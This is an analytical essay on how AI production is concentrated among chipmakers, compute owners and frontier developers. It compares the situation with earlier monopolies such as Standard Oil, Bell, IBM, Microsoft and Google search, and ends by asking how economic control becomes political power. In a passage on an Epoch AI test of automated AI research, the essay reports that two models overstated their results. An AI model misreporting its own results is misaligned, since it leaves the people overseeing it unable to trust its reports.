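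The size of Nvidia's share in chip design depends on the measure. Stead and Hobbs put its share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia supplied 62.5 per cent of the computing power the major chipmakers shipped between April and June, and Google 25.4 per cent. By number of chips, the research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to have 33 per cent of the market in 2027, and chips that Google, Amazon and others design for narrower purposes to have about 60 per cent, according to udn's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026).

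Software has been the barrier to competition in chip design, because programs written for Nvidia's chips were slow to adapt to others. AI is now lowering that barrier. One AI developer told JPMorgan that moving models to chips from Nvidia's rival AMD used to take six to 12 months and now takes three days, because AI models do the engineering. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* also reports that Nvidia's share of leading developers' agreements for future computing has fallen to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025.

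Much of that business is going to Google, which already owns more AI compute than any other company. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to Google's chips, according to an investor newsletter (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic would then depend for its chips on a company that sells a competing model. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals, so a wider choice of chip designs does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan.

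The United States controls who may buy these chips. In November 2026 it extended its licensing rules to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia reports that 2.2 per cent of its revenue comes from customers in China, but DIGITIMES estimates that China accounts for 15 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre business when smuggled chips, Chinese-built data centres abroad and chips rented remotely are included.

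Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main compute suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

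Frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest is used to choose which advertisements and videos to show, serve open-weight models and run many smaller projects. A new developer could in principle rent some of it, though the owner would often be a company with its own frontier model. Such companies do rent to rivals, as when Elon Musk's xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

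Electricity is a barrier even for rich companies. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines take four to eight years to build. Ordinary public authorities have more influence over electricity than over chips. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. A Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre over its effects on groundwater, and Google withdrew the original design (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Such authorities can delay or change a project, but the company can often build elsewhere.

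### Models, users and mutual dependence

The 19 per cent share for the leading frontier developer comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of its traffic in July 2026. Akimitsu cautions that this is a snapshot of one platform. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and its traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Model-making is concentrated by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Epoch AI counted in 2025, and American organisations released 68.

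Among the general public, two companies' products far exceed those figures. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users for OpenAI's products. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (PPC Land, October 2026) reported that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Many people use both, so these figures are not market shares, and a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. Google can also put its model in front of people who never chose it, through search and Android phones. The owner of a phone's operating system could also keep a rival's assistant off it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that the cost of switching deters a business from leaving a supplier once its data, security procedures and staff skills fit that supplier.

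At every stage, a handful of firms or governments could withhold something that others need, which gives them the power to obstruct but not to rule. ASML cannot train a frontier model, and TSMC cannot make advanced chips without ASML's machines. Anthropic cannot serve its customers without rented data centres. Google covers the most stages, since it designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and reaches users directly, but it still needs TSMC and the memory makers. This mutual dependence spreads power among perhaps a dozen companies and three or four governments, but gives little to anyone else. Power would be less spread out if one government could direct several of the companies at once.

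### How a lead could widen

The companies' shares could change quickly if an early lead brings further advantages, such as lower fixed costs per subscriber. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research and training, and one has 100 million subscribers while the other has 10 million. The first spends $100 per subscriber and the second $1,000, so the first can charge less and still have more left over.

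An AI company that earns more can spend more on compute, which helps it build a better model and attract more customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed several large computing deals soon after. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total grew threefold in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the total, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five.

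The leading AI developers could not keep quadrupling their compute every year for long without an economic transformation. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Once the leaders use most of the available compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. To keep quadrupling, spending would then have to more than double every year.

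The recent history of the leading companies is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead in AI reinforces itself. Anthropic had about 70 per cent of OpenAI's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, by OpenAI's estimate, yet it was catching up in revenue and funding. xAI owned most of the compute it used but ended up renting much of it to a competitor. A good model can apparently attract customers and capital faster than a large stock of chips can. This helps challengers, provided they can raise tens of billions of dollars.

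A developer could also widen its lead by keeping its best model for itself. Its engineers would have a better tool than engineers elsewhere, and rivals could not study the model's answers or train on them. A developer might also withhold a model for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Such a pause protects the public, but it also leaves the newest capabilities with the developer while it lasts. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on capabilities, which limits the advantage slightly.

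The most powerful of these mechanisms would be AI that speeds up AI research. If a developer's models help it build better models sooner, and those speed up the next round, a lead of a few months could become very large. This is the accelerating growth in the toy model, where two groups followed the same curve and the one that started earlier pulled away. For growth to accelerate like this, the whole research process has to speed up, and much of that process is waiting for experiments to run. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project and experiments take 60 per cent, making coding ten times faster shortens the project by only 36 per cent, and even instant coding would shorten it by only 40 per cent.

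Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 fits that arithmetic. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed one new model's unusually strong results to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within weeks. The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on a capability index that the lab had tracked over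 time.

Epoch AI tested the inventive part of research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are poor evidence of invention. One task cannot settle whether AI can do this kind of research, and newer models may pass it soon.

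If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, progress will be slower than in the runaway scenario, but compute will be more valuable. When every developer has tireless AI researchers, the one that can run the most experiments has the advantage. Evidence of bottlenecks therefore makes a sudden takeover by one laboratory less worrying, but it does much less to ease concerns about the power of the companies that own the chips.

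### Cheaper training and competition on price

Developers have learned to do more with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At typical efficiency, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a training run of this size would have used less than 2 per cent of its compute over that period.

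*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take 5,000 next year and fewer than 900 the year after. A university or a mid-sized country could afford that many chips, but it would also need to know the methods. Some methods spread through published papers, released models and employees who change jobs. Developers keep others secret, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Compute also remains, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a good method takes many experiments before the final training run.

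The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Any company with enough chips can offer such a model to the public, so nobody can charge much more for it than the cost of the computing. The owner of a closed model can charge a premium only if the model is better, and that premium shrinks as open models catch up. Competition would thus pass most of AI's value to its users, as it has usually done with new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers.

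However, competition among model developers does not guarantee competition among their suppliers. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, as demand outran supply. Some of what developers lose by competing therefore goes to data centre owners, Nvidia and TSMC. Stead and Hobbs describe a worse case, in which a developer makes its systems available to everyone but captures almost all the economic benefit. That would be difficult while customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good, but much easier if rival developers fell several years behind.

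### What open weights can and cannot spread

If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer cannot raise the price, change the model's behaviour or cut the hospital off. This gives the hospital more control over the model, as well as access to it, for as long as its servers last.

Open weights would do less to spread power in an economy where machines do most of the work, because the number of copies an owner can run would then be like the size of a workforce. Google had the equivalent of about 4 million H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025. A university with 100 could download the same model as Google, but could run only one copy for every 40,000 that Google ran. Open weights set a minimum for what people can do with the compute they have, but they don't change how compute is distributed.

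The supply of new open models also depends on compute. Chinese developers own little of it and have rented Nvidia's chips in other countries, a practice that the November 2026 rule restricts. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Existing models would remain available, but a model now a few months behind the frontier could end up years behind. Developers can also stop publishing weights at any time. Open weights are a substantial counterforce today, but the people who benefit from them have little control over whether developers keep releasing them.

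### Ownership and control at Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI

Many people can own the few firms that produce AI, since a company can have millions of shareholders, but their control depends on their votes. At Anthropic, the founders' voting majority comes from their special share rather than their other stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that majority, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026). If they keep the pledge, a table of the richest Americans will show wealth spreading out even though the founders still control the company.

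Anthropic's founders lose their majority once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust that elects most of the board is meant to protect the company's public purpose against its investors. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, and its power has no end date, though it can be amended. Under this arrangement, seven founders and a small group of trustees still make the decisions, and the public cannot remove them.

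Alphabet, Google's parent, concentrates control through a more familiar arrangement. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one vote or none. This gives them slightly more than half of all votes with a much smaller part of the equity. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they would lose votes if they gave away enough of these shares. A pension fund that owns Alphabet stock gets its full share of the profits but cannot outvote the founders.

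A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the equity and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, received about 27 per cent but no such right. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which casts doubt on how independently the charity would act in a dispute.

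An earlier dispute at OpenAI suggests that formal control is not always enough. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI could not operate without its employees. They would have had much less leverage if AI systems had been doing most of the company's research.

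## How earlier technology monopolies arose and ended

The companies that control AI production today could lose that control, as earlier technology companies did. The holders of an early car patent stayed dominant for eight years, and the American telephone company for about seventy. The companies that stayed dominant for decades mostly controlled a bottleneck, meaning a stage of production or distribution that rivals could not cheaply avoid. Economists and lawyers also call this an essential facility. For example, an oil refiner needed a railway, and a telephone maker needed a network to connect its telephones to.

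The shares in the table refer to different kinds of market, and the dates are approximate because control usually faded over several years.

| Company or group | What rivals needed | Peak share | What weakened its control | Period of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Railways and pipelines | About 90% of US refining | New oil fields, then a break-up | 1879–1911 |
| Bell System | Local telephone lines | 98% of long-distance and 85% of local facilities | A break-up | 1913–1984 |
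| IBM | Compatibility with its computers | About 70% of computers, by value | Personal computers | 1950s–1980s |
| Microsoft | Windows | Over 90% of personal computers | The web and smartphones | 1990–2010 |
| Google search | Default positions on phones and browsers | About 90% of US searches | Not yet ended | Since the 2000s |
| Selden patent group | A licence | About 30 car makers | An appeal court | 1903–1911 |

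### Standard Oil and the railways

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, when refiners turned most crude oil into kerosene for lamps. Ten years later the company had about 90 per cent of American refining. A refinery was fairly cheap to build, so new competitors should have cut into that share. But transport was harder to enter, because only a few railways ran from the oil fields of western Pennsylvania to the East Coast.

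Rockefeller's business, later Standard Oil, received rebates from railways from 1868. In some later years it also received drawbacks, which were payments on oil that its competitors shipped, according to Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*. In a hypothetical example, a railway charges $2 a barrel, returns 50 cents to Standard on its own oil and pays it another 50 cents for every barrel a competitor ships. If Standard and its competitors ship equal amounts, transport costs Standard $1 a barrel and everyone else $2. A competitor that refines oil for 40 cents a barrel less than Standard would still have total costs 60 cents a barrel higher.

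A railway saves money on large, regular shipments, which could justify a rebate. It is harder to justify a drawback that way, because it was paid to Standard Oil on other companies' oil. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard helped the railways enforce an agreement to keep rates high and divide the oil traffic. Each railway had a reason to undercut the others in secret, but Standard shipped so much refined oil that it could punish cheating. If a railway with an agreed 30 per cent of the traffic took 35 per cent, Standard could move its own oil to the other lines until the agreed shares were restored. In return, the railways helped Standard buy other refineries and kept new ones out.

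The theory does not explain why the railways chose Standard, since Standard needed a large share of refining before it could police anyone. *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) calls it the dominant theory but looks for a different explanation. By Priest's account, Standard monopolised refining first, then gained control of local pipelines and only later of long-distance ones, so pipelines helped it keep its monopoly but cannot explain how it gained one. *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* (Klein, 2012) defends the railway theory and criticises the government's lawyers for concentrating on the harm to rival refiners instead of the harm to competition.

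*Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958) tested the more popular story that Rockefeller sold below cost until his rivals went bankrupt, and the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* reports that the evidence did not support it. The strategy would also have been expensive, because a company with 90 per cent of sales loses nine dollars for every dollar its rivals lose. It recovers the money only if it can later raise prices without attracting new competitors.

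The Cato article is equally sceptical about the South Improvement Company, an 1872 scheme in which railways would have given special rates to favoured refiners. Public protest ended the scheme before any oil was shipped under it. But Standard bought 22 of its 26 Cleveland competitors in the weeks when they expected the scheme to begin, so the threat of losing access to the railways may have been enough to make them sell.

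Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to about 64 per cent by 1911, largely because companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around new oil fields in Texas. That year the Supreme Court upheld an order that divided Standard into 34 companies. The break-up dispersed control of the oil industry, but ownership stayed with the same people because every Standard shareholder received a proportional stake in each company. Rockefeller was left with about a quarter of each.

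*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that patenting in oil-related fields rose 14.9 per cent, relative to neighbouring fields, after Standard Oil was broken up. The evidence is fairly weak. The paper counts a field as oil-related if the word "oil" appeared in a patent's title or its owner's name between 1931 and 1940, which favours fields where oil research grew after the break-up. Americans were also buying cars in large numbers at the time, which would have encouraged research on petrol even without the break-up.

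### The Bell System

The telephone company built on Alexander Graham Bell's patents had little competition until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then started up, and by 1907 they operated almost half the telephones in the United States. Bell's parent company, AT&T, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines, so their customers could call only nearby places. In 1913 AT&T agreed to connect the independents and to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and the government dropped the threat of an antitrust suit. Over the following decades regulators limited what AT&T could earn but largely left its monopoly alone.

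By 1956 AT&T's local operating companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. The operating companies refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so most Americans could not use another manufacturer's telephone even if it was better and cheaper.

The government sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the government came to accept a much milder settlement. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T because it depended on the company's research arm, Bell Laboratories, which had developed radar in the war and later helped to run a nuclear weapons laboratory. The attorney general then asked AT&T to suggest concessions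 that would do it "no real injury". Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. AT&T's shares had risen about 11 per cent relative to other large companies in early 1954, when the settlement began to take shape, apparently because investors had feared harsher terms.

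### What free licences did for invention

The settlement opened Bell's technology to licensing without changing who owned the telephone network, so Watzinger and colleagues could isolate the effect of licensing. They used patent citations as the measure, because inventors who build on an earlier patent have to cite it. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other companies and inventors, matched by publication year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949.

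Bell's patents and the comparison patents were cited at about the same rate until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent 0.135 times a year, compared with the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. That is an increase of 17 per cent, or about 940 extra citations if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and everyone else by about 6 per cent. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents showed no increase. They made 12 per cent of all citations to Bell's patents, so if interest in Bell's fields had risen generally, their citations should have increased too.

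Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open. An inventor could now use Bell's telephone patents for free but still had no one to sell a telephone to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric. In the other industries where Bell's patents were useful, such as measuring instruments and car parts, Bell did not control the customers. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

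The transistor, invented at Bell Laboratories in 1947, helps to separate the effect of access to a licence from the effect of its price. Bell wanted to look cooperative while the lawsuit continued, so in 1952 it invited representatives of 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a factory tour. Thirty of the companies paid $25,000 each as an advance on royalties. Citations to transistor-related patents rose 52 per cent from 1953, but rose little more when the licences became free in 1956. Access to a licence and some instruction apparently mattered more than the royalty. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the 52 per cent literally, because few patents are comparable to those on the transistor.

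They also found that patenting of all kinds rose about 25 per cent in the narrow technical fields where Bell had to license patents, relative to similar fields. The settlement cannot explain all of that increase, which began in 1953, before anyone knew the settlement's terms. Bell kept investing in research, but regulators let it earn a steady return on what it spent. A company without that guarantee might do less research if it expected to have to give away the results.

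### The break-up of 1984

AT&T went on excluding rivals after 1956, and in 1974 the government sued again. The suit accused the company of refusing to connect other firms' telephones and long-distance services to its local lines, and of steering its purchases to Western Electric. The Defense Department again intervened for AT&T, but this time the Justice Department continued the case. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local networks, and it did so two years later. Seven independent regional companies took them over and had to give every long-distance company equal access.

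The regional companies soon bought more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, and the number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that the break-up increased American patenting in telecommunications by 19 per cent, with a plausible range of 7 to 31 per cent. Bell's patenting fell by about a quarter, but its number of highly cited patents did not fall. Inventors elsewhere also tried a wider variety of technical approaches.

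Bell had possessed some of the missing inventions for years. Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it off the market because they feared people would make fewer calls, according to *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023). Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although Bell had developed much of the technology.

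Foreign manufacturers also gained, because they could now sell to the regional companies. The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978, but a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988. Most of the regional companies later merged again, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. By then, however, mobile networks and the internet gave customers alternatives to the local telephone line.

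### IBM and Microsoft

By the 1960s IBM sold about 70 per cent of American computers, measured by value. Its System/360 family, announced in 1964, ran the same programs on large and small machines. Customers could move to a bigger IBM computer without rewriting their software, but they had to rewrite it if they switched to another manufacturer. IBM also included software and engineers' help in the price of the machine, which left little room for companies that sold only software.

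In 1956 IBM, like Bell, agreed to license its patents. The Justice Department sued it again in January 1969, and later that year IBM began to charge for software separately. The case lasted 13 years, until the government dropped it on the day AT&T agreed to its break-up. By then IBM had launched a personal computer. To get it to market quickly, IBM used a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and both companies remained free to sell to others. Compaq and other manufacturers soon sold compatible machines. IBM still dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers it had always made, but that market mattered less and less, and in 1993 the company lost $8 billion.

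Microsoft's operating system became the next bottleneck. It benefited from a network effect, which means that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because most programs ran on it. In the early 1990s Microsoft also charged many manufacturers a fee for every computer they shipped, with or without its software, so those that installed a competitor's system had to pay for both.

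Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, threatened this position because programs that ran inside a browser could work on any operating system. Microsoft included its own browser with Windows and discouraged computer makers from promoting Netscape, which lost nearly all its users within about five years. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to be broken up. The following year an appeal court agreed that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly but overturned the break-up order. The eventual settlement barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to publish technical details that rivals needed.

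It is hard to say how much court oversight of Microsoft helped the next generation of companies. Google was still small, and nearly all its users reached it through Windows, so Microsoft might have obstructed it without that oversight. But smartphones would probably have weakened Microsoft anyway, as personal computers had weakened IBM while the government's case against it was making no progress. Windows still runs most desktop and laptop computers, but a software company can now reach users without it.

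### Google search

Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches by 2020, when the Justice Department sued it. Most people use whichever search engine their phone or browser comes with, though they can switch. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default, much of it to Apple. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these payments had illegally blocked competition. Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor* summarises Google's reply that it won by building a better product and that device makers remained free to promote competitors such as Microsoft's Bing.

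Suppose a year of searches on one model of phone would earn Google $100 million in advertising, but would earn a rival with fewer advertisers and poorer results only $60 million. Google can bid $61 million to be the phone's default search engine and keep the remaining $39 million. The rival needs more searches to improve its results and attract advertisers, but it cannot afford the default position that would bring them. A lead that began with a better product can therefore last even if the rival's engineers are just as good.

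In 2025 Judge Mehta prohibited exclusive default agreements and ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Both sides have appealed. The government and the states want the appeals court to consider banning the payments, according to Perlman (2026), in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they object to Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without a ban, Google can use its gains from past anticompetitive conduct to buy future defaults.

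Google filed its last written arguments in October 2026, contesting both the finding of monopoly and the duty to share (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google wins, the sharing order will end. The losing side can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

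Some of the companies that could benefit from Google sharing its search results make AI. In November, a technical committee that oversees the sharing told the judge that Google could supply results to generative AI companies and still prevent their use for "grounding", as Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. Grounding, which means basing a chatbot's answers on current search results, is one of the main reasons a chatbot needs a search engine, so the restriction could make the shared results much less useful to Google's newest competitors.

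### The Selden patent and other failures

Famous monopolies are a biased sample, because companies that tried to control an industry and failed are easier to forget. In 1895 the patent lawyer George Selden obtained a patent that, in its supporters' view, covered every car with an internal combustion engine. American Heritage's *Nice Work If You Can Keep It* recounts that car makers first saw the patent as a threat, then realised it could protect them from the dozens of new companies entering the business every year. About thirty of them formed an association, paid a royalty of 1.25 per cent of each car's retail price and decided who else could have a licence.

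The royalty on an $850 Ford Model T would have been less than $11, so the power to refuse a licence mattered more than the money. The association that licensed Selden's patent told Henry Ford that he could not join because he did not know how to manufacture cars. Ford later refused to pay royalties, and the association sued him (The Henry Ford, *Selden Loses Decision in Circuit Court of Appeals*). He lost in 1909 but appealed and went on making cars (The Henry Ford, *Court Decision and Opinion by the United States Circuit Court*). He won in January 1911 by showing that the patent described a different type of engine from the one in Ford's cars (This Day in Automotive History, *Henry Ford loses legal fight of a lifetime, files appeal*).

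The association controlled nothing that Ford physically needed. He could buy steel, hire mechanics and sell to the public without its help, and only a court could stop him. Even if he had lost, the patent would have expired in 1912. Standard Oil's rivals, by contrast, could not deliver their oil during a dispute with a railway. But even without the Selden patent, the car industry soon became concentrated. Ford had about half the American market by the early 1920s, and three companies later dominated it, because large factories made cars much more cheaply than small ones. An industry can become concentrated without a bottleneck if size brings a large enough advantage.

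Thomas Edison and other film pioneers seemed to have a stronger position. In 1908 they pooled their patents on cameras and projectors and signed an exclusive agreement with Eastman Kodak, the main supplier of film. Independent producers used foreign equipment and imported film, and many moved to California. Eastman began selling to them in 1911. Control over a supply that depends on another company's cooperation lasts only as long as that company finds the arrangement profitable. By the time a court ruled against the patent pool in 1915, the independents had overtaken most of its members.

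### Where AI follows the pattern and where it departs from it

Several stages of AI production are bottlenecks of this kind. Some of their owners compete with their customers, as Bell did and as Google now does with Anthropic. Google and Apple also control the phones on which many people use AI assistants, so either could sell the right to be the default assistant, as Apple now does for search.

Bell's free patents helped small companies in industries where Bell did not control the customers. Free open-weight models should similarly help law firms and software start-ups more than they help anyone who wants to compete with the owners of the data centres. The comparison is limited because a patent gives only permission and instructions, whereas a downloaded model can be used at once.

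Breaking up AI companies would likewise help more at some stages of the AI supply chain than at others. After the Bell break-up, most of the new inventions came from existing companies with the relevant skills, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer. Many AI developers already make models only slightly behind the best, so they could expand if a dominant competitor had to stop excluding them. But no company is close to matching ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so dividing ASML would not produce a second manufacturer for years.

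AI is also much more general than anything the earlier monopolists controlled. The 1956 settlement could confine Bell to telecommunications because the telephone business had fairly clear boundaries, and new industries then grew up outside those boundaries. A company whose product can do legal work, design drugs and write software would be hard to confine in the same way. Technologies from outside the earlier monopolies also weakened them, as when electric light replaced kerosene and smartphones made Windows less important. If AI systems do most of the inventing, the company with the best ones may be the first to invent whatever would have replaced it.

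The case of the answering machine suggests that this might not always protect the leader. Bell had an answering machine but suppressed it to protect its existing business, which left an opening for anyone else who could build one. A dominant AI company might hold back a cheaper product for the same reason. Its rivals could exploit the opening only if they had AI good enough to make the invention themselves and the computing power to offer it.

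Antitrust law is less useful when technology changes quickly. AT&T was broken up in 1984, 35 years after the first suit to separate it from Western Electric. The Google case began two years before the release of ChatGPT and is still under appeal. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computing needed to train a given model would fall about 47,000-fold in the six years the case has lasted. A judge can therefore end up writing rules for a market that no longer exists. But fast change can also hurt the market leader. Chatbots became a serious competitor to Google's search engine within three years, before any court order had taken effect.

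The biggest difference may be in who does the work. The Bell System had about a million employees in 1974, and many of its researchers took what they knew to other companies. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to start a semiconductor company in California, and Gordon Teal joined Texas Instruments, then a small firm. Watzinger and colleagues identified 4,477 former Bell employees who held patents, and more than 12,000 people outside Bell who had invented something with them. After 1955, these two groups cited Bell's patents slightly less while everyone else cited them more, which suggests that people with connections to Bell already had better access.

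A company whose researchers are AI systems would not lose knowledge this way, because its systems could not resign to start a competitor. It could also run as many copies of its best system as its chips allowed. It would still have to guard against theft, because someone who copied the model's weights would get the whole research staff at once.

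## How economic control becomes political power

Courts and legislatures helped to end several of the earlier technology monopolies. A company that controlled its government as well as its market might escape them, so a great deal depends on the argument's third premise, that economic control becomes political power. The owners of AI could turn one into the other by four routes:

- buying influence, through lobbying, campaign money and jobs for officials
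- making the state depend on them as a supplier
- removing the leverage that people have as workers, taxpayers and soldiers
- replacing the officials and soldiers who could refuse an order

For centuries, companies have bought influence and made governments depend on them. People's leverage, and the chance that someone refuses an order, would disappear only if machines did much of the work people do now.

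### Buying influence

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the bankers who came to rule Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both more ability to influence officials and more need to. A firm with a secure position can credibly promise an official a well-paid job years from now. It also has more need of influence, because a government can seize profits that come from an early lead or a bottleneck without doing much harm to production. The firm can then use its influence to keep competitors out, which leaves it with more money to spend on politics and more profit to protect.

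Firms in a competitive industry have less reason to lobby than a dominant firm does. Suppose a new rule would add $100 million a year to an industry's profits, and the campaign for it would cost $5 million. A firm with 90 per cent of the market would gain $90 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. If fifty firms had 2 per cent each, each would gain $2 million, so none would pay unless others shared the bill.

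Even large firms spend very little of their revenue on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue. Zingales suggests that small sums can be effective when the other side is the general public, which rarely organises. He also thinks the prospect of a future job can influence officials without anyone mentioning it. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers, although the law prohibited such mergers. The treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, worked to persuade fellow Democrats to change the law, left office in July 1999 and joined the merged company that October for $15 million a year. Zingales offers no evidence of a bargain, and Rubin may have thought the law was out of date. Such influence is hard to prove or rule out because it leaves few traces.

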